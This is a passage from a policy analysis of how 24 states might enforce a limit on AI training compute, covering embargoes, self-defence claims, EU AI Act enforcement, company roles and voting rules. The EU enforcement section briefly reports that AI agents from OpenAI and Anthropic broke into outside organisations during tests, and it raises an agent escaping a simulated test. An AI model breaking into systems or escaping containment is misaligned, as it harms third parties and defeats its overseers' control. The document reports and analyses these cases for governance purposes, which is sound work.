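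The drafters themselves say growing membership would bring in the superpowers only if it happened early. Once a government believes superintelligence is near, it may accept huge economic losses for a chance of total victory.

MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world treats states that seek dangerous technology against its wishes. Most countries imposed severe sanctions on North Korea, and other states repeatedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. But North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, with an economy far smaller than the United States has. The American government and the dollar were also central to the sanctions on both countries, and sanctions usually depend on them to work. The 24 states would not have that support if they tried to sanction the United States.

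Members that belong to the EU would also find it difficult to impose penalties at the same time as the others. EU sanctions normally need the agreement of all 27 governments, so an EU government outside the compute body could block penalties that the body had already triggered. The founding agreement could allow these members to apply only the measures within their national powers until the EU had decided.

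### The claim to a right of self-defence

After economic measures, the last step in the ControlAI plan is for members to recognise that extremely dangerous AI research is an imminent threat comparable to an armed attack, and that in extreme cases a member may claim the right to defend itself. This could mean a strike on a data centre.

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, but Article 51 preserves their right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, since nobody fires a weapon and the operators may intend no harm. Some governments and lawyers accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but only if force is necessary and there is very little time to try anything else. The risk that a developer might lose control of its model at an unknown date would not meet that test.

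Members also cannot change the law for outsiders by agreeing among themselves, because a treaty does not bind states that have not accepted it. In the closest precedent, Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and argued that it was defending itself against future nuclear weapons. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

The drafters could answer that no one writing the Charter foresaw a technology that might kill everyone before any attack had taken place. That is a serious reason to change the law, but it does not show that the law has changed. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty includes a similar last resort in Article XII, which acknowledges a right to narrow, targeted cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods have failed. The legal position is somewhat better between parties, since they would have accepted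 the clause, and MIRI expects the United States and China to be among them. The same objections apply to operations against a non-party.

The 24 states also lack the means to make such a threat believable. Britain is the only named member with nuclear weapons. It could hardly say exactly which training run would lead it to use them, and using them would be catastrophic for Britain as well. A founding agreement does not need the clause, and including it would probably drive away governments that might otherwise accept inspections and trade rules.

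### How long an outsider could hold out

Suppose the 24 states somehow stopped all deliveries of AI chips to the United States. MIRI notes that chips break down with use and become obsolete, so an outsider's stock would gradually shrink. The table assumes, for illustration, that 10% of the chips fail each year and that the stock would otherwise double every year. It also assumes that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, the lowest estimate Barnett reported. *Effective compute* is the number of chips adjusted for these better methods.

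| Years after the cut-off | Chips, with the cut-off | Chips, without it | Effective compute, with the cut-off | Effective compute, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 2 | 2.7 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 8 | 20 | 216 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 32 | 143 | 7,776 |

Under the cut-off, American developers would need nearly five and a half years to reach the effective compute they would otherwise have had after three. But their capability would still grow every year, because better methods would more than make up for the chips that failed. Growth would stop only if two thirds of the chips failed each year.

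Even with the cut-off, developers could still do training runs above the limit. After five years of failures at this rate, Google's remaining chips could perform 10^27 FLOP in about ten days if all were used at once, compared with six days now. The cut-off might also slow progress in methods, since researchers need chips for experiments, but a compute limit that relied on chips wearing out would take effect too late to be useful.

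The members could not stop deliveries at once. TSMC and Micron would continue to supply American companies, and ASML's refusal to sell machines would affect only factories built later. The United States would use that time to expand production at home. A superpower could plausibly build its own supply chain within a few years, and the threat of an embargo would give it a reason to start immediately. Members may therefore gain more from offering a secure supply in return for inspections than from imposing an embargo.

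### Retaliation and the first member to leave

The US government would probably respond before the embargo took effect. Its possible responses differ a good deal, and which of the named members would be hurt most depends on the response it chooses.

| Possible American response | Members most exposed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop exports of lithography parts | The Netherlands | ASML needs the light sources from San Diego |
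| Direct memory orders to Micron | South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung would lose sales to a competitor |
| Restrict chips, cloud services and AI models | The United Kingdom and Germany | Their companies and public offices rely on American providers |
| Raise tariffs | Germany and Japan | Both export many cars and machines to the United States |
| Reduce military protection | South Korea and Japan | Both rely on American forces against nuclear-armed neighbours |

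Members are especially vulnerable in cloud services, which the US government can restrict within a day. The directive that interrupted access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 did so without being aimed at allied governments. A hospital or tax office that has built its work around an American service cannot replace it in a week. Members also hold at most 18% of the world's AI compute and buy most of their chips from American designers, so a mutual embargo would hurt them before it hurt the United States.

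China could also retaliate, by restricting exports of rare earths. It refines most of the world's supply, which manufacturers need for motors and chip-making equipment, and it tightened its export controls on them in 2025. Members that pressure both superpowers at once could face retaliation from both.

Of the things members could lose, American military protection is the hardest to replace. Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom belong to NATO, and Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States. If the American government merely suggested that its protection depended on chip deliveries, the defence ministries in Seoul and Tokyo would oppose the embargo.

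South Korea would probably be the first member to want to leave. It faces North Korea across a land border, chips are its largest export, and Micron could take some of its customers permanently. The Netherlands has less reason to leave on its own, since ASML has no competitor for its most advanced machines. But the United States would try hardest to win over the Dutch for that same reason, perhaps by offering to spare only the Netherlands.

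Such an offer could persuade a member to leave even if it is almost sure that each of its partners will stay. Suppose the embargo costs a member 2 in lost exports and 3 in retaliation, and the member gains 8 if the embargo succeeds. The United States offers to cancel the retaliation and pay the member 2 if it leaves, which would also end the embargo. The member stays only if 8 times the chance of success, minus 5, is more than 2, so it needs a chance above 87.5%. If success depends on four other governments and each is 95% certain to keep the embargo, the chance is 0.95^4, or about 81%, so the member leaves.

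If the other members compensated it with 1 unit, a chance of 75% would be enough for it to stay. A penalty of 1 for leaving would have the same effect. ControlAI admits that the first version of its plan does not deal with American pressure on single members, and it suggests very heavy penalties for defectors. Compensation seems better, because heavy penalties may deter governments from signing. The compensation fund would have to exist before the embargo began, since members would struggle to negotiate payments while each was receiving American offers.

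Leicht thinks the whole strategy is unworkable. He argues that the ControlAI plan gives members no way to back out gradually and rewards any state that defects, and that it would be "economically suicidal" for countries to use their position in the chip supply chain. He adds that openly trying to constrain American companies from abroad makes safety policies less popular in the United States. ControlAI's drafters reply that leaders would accept such costs if they believed that even the best outcome of the race would leave their state at the mercy of a superpower. Amadori points to more than 70 British politicians who have called on the prime minister to lead an agreement against superintelligence. Their call shows some political interest, but politicians can support it without accepting a trade war.

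Forethought recommends that allies bargain with the United States instead of pressuring it, and that they build up factories, robots and chip production that remain valuable as AI improves. This approach avoids retaliation and would suit governments that mainly fear being left behind. It would do little to limit training and could even speed it up, because the allies would be helping the United States win the race.

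An automatic embargo on a superpower therefore looks too dangerous for the 24 states to write into a founding agreement. They could still agree that no member will help an outsider replace an input that another member has withheld. Existing export-control regimes have a similar rule against undercutting, and Trager and colleagues recommend one for AI. It would make a Dutch refusal more effective without obliging South Korea to start one of its own.

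### Why the Security Council cannot enforce the limit

The International Atomic Energy Agency can refer a nuclear violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. A compute body with the same power could avoid relying on its own members' trade policy only if sanctions won nine of the Council's 15 votes and drew no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The United States and China would each veto a measure against a training run on their own territory. They could do so even as parties to the dispute, because the UN Charter requires parties to abstain in some votes on peaceful settlement but not in votes on enforcement.

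No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so the 24 states could seek a resolution there with a two-thirds majority. The resolution would only be a recommendation. States that wanted to impose sanctions could cite it as political support, but it would not release them from their trade obligations or give them a right to use force.

The Council could help somewhat against a smaller outsider, as long as no permanent member had a stake in the project. Governments with nuclear weapons share an interest in preventing others from acquiring them, which made the Council's sanctions on North Korea possible. Trager and colleagues point out that the great powers' interests in AI diverge more. Even the agreement on North Korea has weakened, and in 2024 Russia used its veto to end the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. For a data centre in the Gulf, much would depend on who owned the chips,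 because the United States could use its veto to protect an American company.

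## Reaching companies based outside the membership

Members can also deal with a company directly, regardless of its government's position on the body. A state can regulate a company that is based, has data centres or sells in its territory. Members can most easily regulate an outside company through its sales, but sales rules apply to the finished model and usually come too late to stop the training run.

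### Headquarters, data centres and sales

A member state can forbid a company based on its territory from training above the limit anywhere in the world, and can fine the company or prosecute its managers if it does. International law generally accepts that states may regulate what their own nationals do abroad. However, "based" can be defined in different ways. Google DeepMind is a British company with an American parent. If the agreement goes by place of incorporation, DeepMind would need the body's approval for a run, but Google could have its staff in California do the same run without approval. If it goes by the ultimate parent company, as the American chip rules do, DeepMind would count as American. Drafters can reduce the problem by covering all companies incorporated or managed in a member state and any companies they control.

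A government has authority over the data centres in its territory, whoever uses them. If an American company trains a model in Britain, the British government can send inspectors and order the data centre's operator to end the run. But the company can usually rent chips somewhere else.

A company that sells in a member state has to meet that state's conditions, which can include answering questions about how it trained its model. If the company refuses to answer, members can fine it or bar it from selling to their customers. American courts do not normally enforce fines imposed by foreign governments, so a fine works only if the company has assets in the members' territory or wants to keep selling there.

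| Company's link to a member | Before and during the run | After the run |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Members can require approval and order a halt, but cannot inspect a site abroad | Members can forbid the company to release the model anywhere |
| Data centre | Members can inspect the site, refuse the run or order the operator to stop it | Members can stop the model running on those chips, but not on others |
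| Sales | Members can ask for notice and information, and warn that they will refuse the model | Members can test, restrict or ban the model in their own markets |

### What the EU can demand of outside developers

The EU's AI Act is the best evidence of what control over a market can achieve, because most of the leading developers it covers are based outside the EU. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the law applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as placed on the market when it first becomes available there, whether through a download, a cloud service or an app that contains it. Before placing a model on the market, a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators can contact.

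The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models, and so classes it as posing *systemic risk*. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Providers of models in either group must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is less capable than its training compute suggests, and if the Commission agrees, these duties end.

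The 10^25 figure works as a reporting threshold because notification is not a request for permission. The duty to give notice in advance is still important. By the rough calculation used earlier, 100,000 H100s pass 10^25 FLOP on the third day of a run. If the company waited until then and took the full two weeks, a month-long run would be more than half finished when the notice arrived.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, a law that postponed other parts of the AI Act, did not change that date. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The percentage gives the higher figure when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company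 with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Commission's AI Office, which handles these cases, can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may then request that a provider reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine. Recalling a model would achieve little if people have already downloaded its weights.

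### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"* quotes her as confirming that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China. Each request sets a deadline and warns of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

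More requests followed after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during tests. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since.

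As far as public reporting shows, the Commission had not fined a model provider or had a model withdrawn under these powers by early December. The newest market ban, which took effect on 2 December, forbids the sale and use of AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban does not concern training compute. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) describes the penalties.

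Four months is a short trial, but these first cases suggest that a regulator can make foreign companies answer questions. It is less clear that the regulator can check the answers. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* puts the AI Office's staff at around 125, and Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) counts 36 in the unit that evaluates models. Uuk reports that civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament objected in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results. The EU would struggle to catch a developer in Texas that used 2×10^25 FLOP but reported 9×10^24.

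### Whether the law reaches training at all

Article 2 excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market. But the Commission says a provider's duties cover the model's whole life, starting with its large pre-training run. These positions are compatible if the company eventually sells the model in the EU, because it must then show that it also managed the risks during training. They are much harder to reconcile if the model never reaches the EU market.

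The test incidents have turned this into a practical dispute, which only the EU's Court of Justice can settle. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the AI Act, argue that the law leaves Europeans unprotected during research and testing. The Commission's spokesman replies that the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a provider's loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher quoted in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), sees no consensus and describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a product enters the market. The exclusion also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and lawyers could argue about whether an agent that escapes from a simulated test counts.

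A compute agreement should avoid this problem by making its duties apply from the start of a training run. Members could then act against companies that are based in their territory or use their data centres, without waiting for a product to be released. If a company's only link to the members is sales, the agreement could require it to give notice before a run as a condition of selling the model later.

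The Commission also interprets "placing on the market" to include a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential for a product or service it provides to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer that kept its newest model private might therefore still have duties if it used the model to operate a service for European customers, but would probably have none if it used the model only to design its successor.

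### Who signed, who refused and what Europeans could not get

The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help companies comply. Independent experts drafted its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta publicly refused to sign that July, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that refuses has the same legal duties, but it must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

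The large American developers mostly chose to cooperate when the alternative was more paperwork in a rich market. The Act does not forbid training runs above any size, so they have not had to choose between that market and a training run. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to an actual limit on size.

Companies have sometimes chosen to exclude Europeans. Meta's licences for Llama 3.2 in 2024 and Llama 4 in 2025 denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use the models that process images. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation. Both releases came before the AI Act's duties for model providers began, so they are evidence about European regulation in general, not about the compute threshold.

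Anthropic's Mythos model was also hard to get in Europe, for different reasons. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave the preview version only to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission met with the company four or five times without getting access, while the British AI Security Institute could test the model directly. The US government then severely restricted the model's distribution abroad, and the EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of talks before it could run tests, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*.

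Members of a compute body could be in the same position. They cannot threaten to keep a model off their market if the company does not want to sell it there or its government has forbidden the sale. They would also have no legal basis for testing the model.

### Training in Texas, selling in Germany

Suppose the 24 states set a limit of 10^25 FLOP, and an American developer plans a run of 10^26 FLOP in Texas for a model it wants to sell in all 24. The members can demand notice, ask for test results and declare that they will not admit the model, but they cannot stop the run.

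Whether a refusal changes the developer's plans depends on how much the developer earns from the members. For example, a model might bring in 100 units of income, 25 of them from the 24 member states, and cost 60 to train and run. Without the members' customers, the developer would still earn 75 and make a profit of 15, so it would go ahead. The refusal would stop the run only if costs were between 75 and 100. If the members provided half the income, the refusal would stop the run if costs were between 50 and 100.

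The timing of a refusal also matters, because a developer that has already trained the model has spent most of the money and cannot get it back by giving up the other 75 units. The developer could also offer members a smaller model that complies with the limit. If that model earned 20 of the 25 units, the refusal would cost the developer only 5. The agreement would have to say whether a small model trained on the outputs of a prohibited one counts as a separate model, because members that accepted it would be importing some of what they had refused.

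Even if a refusal is fully effective, the developer can still use the model for research and sell it to everyone else, and people in member states might access it through foreign accounts.

As with an import ban, Germany and the Netherlands probably could not refuse the model by themselves, here because the AI Act leaves individual governments little room to add restrictions. They would need the Commission to act or the EU to change the law. Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom would have to pass their own laws, because the Act gives their regulators no powers. If only those three refused the model and Germany admitted it, the developer would lose much less.

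In the reverse case, the German company whose training run the members refused moves it to a rented data centre in Texas. Germany does not control that site, but the company, its managers and its bank accounts are still in Germany. The German government can fine the company, demand the training records and forbid it to release the model. It can do the same if the company uses an American subsidiary, as long as the agreement covers companies that a member's company controls. Without access to the building, inspectors would have to rely on the records.

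The founders could then move the whole business to the United States. Germany could then control only sales, as with the American developer. Few companies would move to escape a single refusal, since they would have to relocate staff and might lose public contracts. A company that expects every future model to exceed the limit has a much stronger reason to go. Moving the run to Britain would not help, because Britain is a member and applies the same limit.

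### A place for companies inside the body

Members cannot compel most of the leading developers, so they might offer them a role instead. Companies know how long training runs take, how to split them across sites and which records are easy to falsify. Regulators need that knowledge, and Virkkunen says evaluating the newest models is becoming harder. The danger is *capture*, in which the regulated companies gain so much influence that the regulator starts serving their interests.

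The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, admits companies as paying members of its technical sectors. These companies work with government experts on standards but have no vote when governments amend its treaties or elect its leaders. A company normally needs its own government's approval to join. A compute body should not copy that rule, because it would let the US government decide which American companies could take part in a body the United States had not joined.

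Each member state of the International Labour Organization sends four delegates to its annual conference: two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. Each delegate votes separately, and a new labour convention needs two thirds of the votes. If the 24 states copied this and gave the employers' seats to AI companies and the workers' seats to independent scientists, passing a lower compute limit would need 64 of the 96 votes.

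With one vote per government, nine of the 24 states must vote no to block a two-thirds decision. In the three-part version, it takes 33 no votes. If all 24 company delegates opposed the lower limit, they would need only nine more votes, which the government delegates of five states could supply. The 48 government delegates could not pass the limit alone, even if they all voted for it.

The labour system also depends on two organised groups with opposing interests. Scientists have no comparable organisation, and some work for the developers or hope to. The employers' delegates come from the member states, so OpenAI would be represented only through a European or Asian branch.

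| Role for companies | What members gain | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No seat | Clear independence | Rules that developers can easily evade or cannot follow |
| Observer: attends and speaks when invited | Warnings about mistakes in drafts | Large companies can afford to attend everything |
| Non-voting member, as in the telecommunication union | Regular technical work and some income | Dependence on company staff and fees |
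| Votes, as in the labour organisation | Companies may accept rules they helped to make | Companies and a few states can block a lower limit |

Non-voting membership in a technical committee seems the best choice for a compute body. The EU's AI Act Advisory Forum is similar in that it gives advice but does not take enforcement decisions. In November 2026 its members elected one co-chair for commercial interests, from the Portuguese company Starkdata, and one for non-commercial interests, from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe. A compute body's committee could work on how to count FLOP or what a training log should contain.

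Companies should have no part in decisions on individual applications. An application to train a large model describes the developer's plans, which its competitors would want to see. The ban also has to cover company employees on government delegations. At the International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, some governments have included people from shipping companies in their delegations, so an industry without a vote can still influence how states vote. Members should have to disclose who employs their delegates and exclude anyone with a financial interest in the case.

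### What the evaluator pledges and the White House accord could replace

In September 2026 the developers made promises that could reduce the need for some of these rules. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, coordinate the pace of progress and support global cooperation. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in without waiting for others. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026) that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same.

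Evaluators inside a company could see a training run in progress, which the members could not arrange themselves in Texas. If the developers agreed to share the findings, the 24 states might need fewer tests of their own. But the pledges give no government a right to the results, and a company can withdraw its invitation. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays reports that the British AI Security Institute would not get access to new models from either company. The reports appeared in the same month as the pledges, and Anthropic had now declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

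President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...* (September 2026) notes that it is voluntary and that nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

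An external auditor could confirm how much compute a developer used, if that were part of the audit. Members could then accept the auditor's report in place of some of the paperwork they require, which would make it cheaper for an American company to comply with their rules. None of the measures that the Associated Press lists limits the size of a training run or gives another country a say in it. The signatories do not include Mistral or any Chinese developers.

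American policy may also change. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, and that the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement as a result. The 24 states should therefore not name the accord in their founding agreement. They could require companies that sell in their markets to give the secretariat the reports from any outside evaluator or auditor they already use. If a company stopped using one, it would have to arrange an equivalent review before selling its next model there.

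## Choosing between unanimity, majority and weighted votes

If every member of an international body can veto its decisions, each government risks little by joining, but the body may decide very little. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, analyse this as a trade-off between two costs. *Exploitation costs* are the losses that members suffer when others outvote them. *Decision costs* are the time and concessions needed to collect enough votes. A higher voting threshold reduces exploitation costs and increases decision costs.

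Suppose some of the 24 states want to lower the compute limit from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP. Under a simple majority, 13 governments without AI companies could impose the change on Germany and the United Kingdom, which would bear much of the cost. Either of those two could block it indefinitely if the vote had to be unanimous.

Posner and Sykes consider all the existing systems unsatisfactory, and they blame this more on how hard voting rules are to design than on great-power politics. In theory they prefer *quadratic voting*, in which members buy votes and the total price is the square of the number bought. One vote costs 1 unit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. A state that cares ten times as much as another would buy about ten times as many votes, so strong interests would count for more without giving anyone a veto. They concede that the system may be too unusual to adopt soon. Governments would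 also find it hard to defend a safety limit if members could openly buy votes on it.

### Which organisations use which rule

Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, collected the original voting rules of 266 international organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. About 45% chose majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting.

Blake and Payton argue that no voting rule gives founders all four things they want: control over decisions, the right members, compliance, and an organisation that can respond to change. Unanimity gives each state control and encourages compliance, since governments have little reason to break a rule they could have vetoed, but it makes the organisation slow. Majority voting is faster but can deter states that expect to be outvoted from joining. Weighted voting attracts powerful states but gives small ones less reason to comply with the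 results.

The table gives Blake and Payton's estimates of how much more likely founders are to choose a rule when the organisation has a certain feature.

| Feature of the organisation | Rule that becomes more likely | Increase in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with security | Unanimity | 48 |
| Deals with economics, but not as a bank or commodity body | Unanimity | 36 |
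| Is a bank or fund | Weighted voting | 76 |
| Regulates a single commodity | Weighted voting | 30 |
| Has a major power among its founders | Weighted voting | 8 |

Larger organisations are also less likely to require unanimity. For an organisation with none of these features, the estimated probability of unanimity is about 50% with five founders, 25% with 15 and close to zero above 40. The security purpose of a 24-state compute body therefore favours unanimity, but its fairly large membership favours majority voting.

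Founders sometimes choose a voting rule to persuade one state to join. Australia was the only developed country among the founders of the International Bauxite Association, whose members produced the ore used to make aluminium. Australia wanted unanimity, and the other founders agreed so that it would join. The Netherlands could make a similar demand of a compute body because it is home to ASML.

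Blake and Payton's data cover the voting rules that founders chose, which is weak evidence of which rules work. A security organisation may have adopted unanimity because its founders would accept nothing else, and then achieved very little. The data also include only one rule for each organisation, the one its highest body initially used for ordinary decisions, whereas a drafter can use several.

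### How often a proposal would pass

Under a unanimity rule, a proposal quickly becomes less likely to pass as members are added. Suppose each member accepts a proposal with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. Two members would both accept it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), but all 24 would accept it only about 0.5% of the time (0.8^24). It would get the 16 votes needed for a two-thirds majority 96% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities and thresholds.

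| Chance that each member accepts | Two members, both needed | 24 members, all needed | 24 members, three quarters (18) | 24 members, two thirds (16) | 24 members, simple majority (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 36% | Almost never | 10% | 33% | 79% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.5% | 81% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 29% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

For unanimity among 24 to succeed half the time, each member would have to accept with a probability of about 0.97.

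Real governments do not vote independently, because they read the same evidence and often share interests. Suppose the case for a lower limit is clear three quarters of the time, and each member then accepts with probability 0.99. When the case is weak, each accepts with probability 0.23. The average is still 0.8, but unanimity now succeeds 59% of the time and a two-thirds vote 75%. Shared evidence and interests therefore make unanimity far more workable and remove most of the advantage of a two-thirds vote.

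Governments also bargain, and diplomats who know a text will fail usually rewrite it or offer something in return for support before putting it to a vote. If their concessions raised each member's chance of accepting from 0.8 to 0.95, all 24 would accept 29% of the time instead of 0.5%. But the concessions may weaken the proposal, and under unanimity every member can demand something for its vote. Members can also use a veto as leverage in a different dispute. During the Libyan war in 2011, France wanted to keep political control of the campaign outside NATO. Turkey disagreed and blocked NATO's own planning, as Blake and Payton describe. Under a two-thirds rule, a proposer who thought one state was demanding too much could seek another state's vote instead.

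Groups of members may also vote together. If nine of the 24 members belonged to the EU and always took a common position, they could block any decision that needs a two-thirds majority. The founders should count the votes such groups would hold before they choose a threshold.

### Why members obey a vote they lost

A two-thirds vote achieves little if the outvoted states ignore it, and an international body usually cannot force them to comply. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) models this problem. In the model, each state knows whether a proposal would help or hurt it, and the proposal works only if every state carries it out.

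Suppose a measure brings each of the 24 states a benefit of 1, but carrying it out imposes a burden of 0.5 on each supporter and 2 on each opponent. Each supporter then has a net gain of 0.5 and each opponent a net loss of 1. With 16 supporters and eight opponents, total gains (16 × 0.5) and total losses (8 × 1) both equal 8. The measure is worth adopting only if more than 16 states support it, which makes two thirds the natural threshold.

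If each opponent of a decision loses *L* and each supporter gains *G*, total gains equal total losses when the share of members in support is *L*/(*L* + *G*). The voting threshold should therefore be one half when *L* and *G* are equal, three quarters when an opponent loses three times as much as a supporter gains, and 90% when an opponent loses nine times as much. A drafter can rarely measure these amounts, but can often judge whether a decision would hurt opponents much more than it helps supporters.

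In the example, an outvoted state saves 1 by refusing to carry out the measure. If its refusal ended all cooperation, it would also lose the benefits of later decisions. When those decisions are worth an average of 0.2 each to the state, it obeys only if it expects at least five more of them, or more than five if it values future benefits less than present ones. Unanimity is the best rule that members will respect if the organisation decides too rarely or its members' governments are too unstable.

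Maggi and Morelli find that shared interests favour majority voting, even though they also make unanimity easier to reach, because they make it easier to keep outvoted members cooperating. Payments to those members also help. Organisations suited to neither rule alone do best with unanimity on high-stakes questions and majority voting on the rest. The model also predicts that organisations will move from unanimity to majority voting as they grow, and never in the opposite direction. The International Organization for Standardization made that change in the 1970s.

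In the model, founders do not know which side of future votes they will be on. The founders of a compute body would have a good idea, because nearly every reduction in the limit would hurt Britain and Germany more than a state without AI developers. Those two would probably ask for high thresholds or compensation before signing. A right to leave can also reassure states that fear being outvoted. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations founded between 1945 and 2014 and found exit clauses more common under majority or weighted voting than under unanimity.

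### Two councils for the same treaty

MIRI's drafts propose very different voting rules. Its September 2025 draft creates a council of 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat, but without the veto they hold at the UN. All the parties elect the other ten members for two-year terms. The council seeks consensus for 24 hours and then decides by majority, except that appointing or removing the agency's head requires a two-thirds vote.

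The ten elected members can therefore outvote the five permanent members on any decision if all ten agree. They could approve a challenge inspection in Texas or appoint a head even if all five objected. Ten members are also enough for a quorum, so the five could not stop a decision by walking out.

In the November 2025 text by Scher and colleagues, the council starts with two members, the United States and China. It can act only if both agree, and either can veto decisions by the technical staff. Other states may join later if the council's members agree. Until then, the council can invite some of them to its discussions, but they have no vote.

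| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the council | 15 | 2 at first |
| Votes needed to change policy | 8, if all attend | 2 |
| Can the United States or China block alone? | No | Yes |
| Chance of passing, if each member accepts with a probability of 0.8 | 99.6% | 64% |
| Role of other parties | Elect ten members | Attend by invitation |

The September council could act even if one great power objected, and smaller states would have real influence in it. But the United States and China seem unlikely to ratify a treaty that lets ten other governments send inspectors into their data centres, or to comply if those governments tried. The November council is easier for both to join because neither can be outvoted. However, the other parties give up any vote on a limit that binds them, and a country under suspicion can block a challenge inspection of its own sites.

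Scher and colleagues partly make up for this veto by encouraging the United States and China to check on each other with their own intelligence services. Inspectors from both countries would also have to give written approval for any run above the monitoring threshold. Scher and colleagues expect the council to grow, but each new member would add another veto. If each member independently has an 80% chance of accepting a proposal, three members would all accept it 51% of the time, and five members 33% of the time.

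A veto over changes to a compute limit favours members that want the limit loose. When a council cannot agree, the old limit stays in force but becomes less strict as AI methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, then after a two-year deadlock developers could do with the permitted compute what previously took nine times as much.

Drafters can correct for this by making the limit fall each year unless members vote to stop it. If it fell threefold each year, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would become about 3.3×10^24 after one year and 1.1×10^24 after two. Governments would have accepted the schedule when they ratified, so later reductions would not surprise them. The limit could fall faster than actual progress warrants and start to restrict harmless work, so a fairly small number of votes should be able to pause the schedule.

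### When votes follow compute

The 24 states could work with equal votes because none of them dominates AI development, but that would change if the United States wanted to join. According to *Reconciling Power and Equality* (2000), larger states may take less part if votes aren't weighted, or use their influence behind the scenes to undo decisions. Similarly, the US Congress passed the Kassebaum Amendment in 1985 to cut American payments to the UN unless states' votes on the budget reflected their contributions.

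Compute would be a bad basis for weighting votes in a compute body. If the United States joined the 24 and held 75% of the votes, it could pass any two-thirds decision alone, including one to raise the limit, and the other 24 members could pass nothing without it. By Epoch AI's figures, its share would be even larger, at least 80% of the members' total. Even if every country joined, its 72% of the world's AI compute would still be more than two thirds. A government could also gain votes by buying chips, which is the conduct the body is trying to restrain.

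A cap on any one state's votes would reduce the problem. The table assumes 25 members, a two-thirds threshold and equal shares for the 24 members other than the United States.

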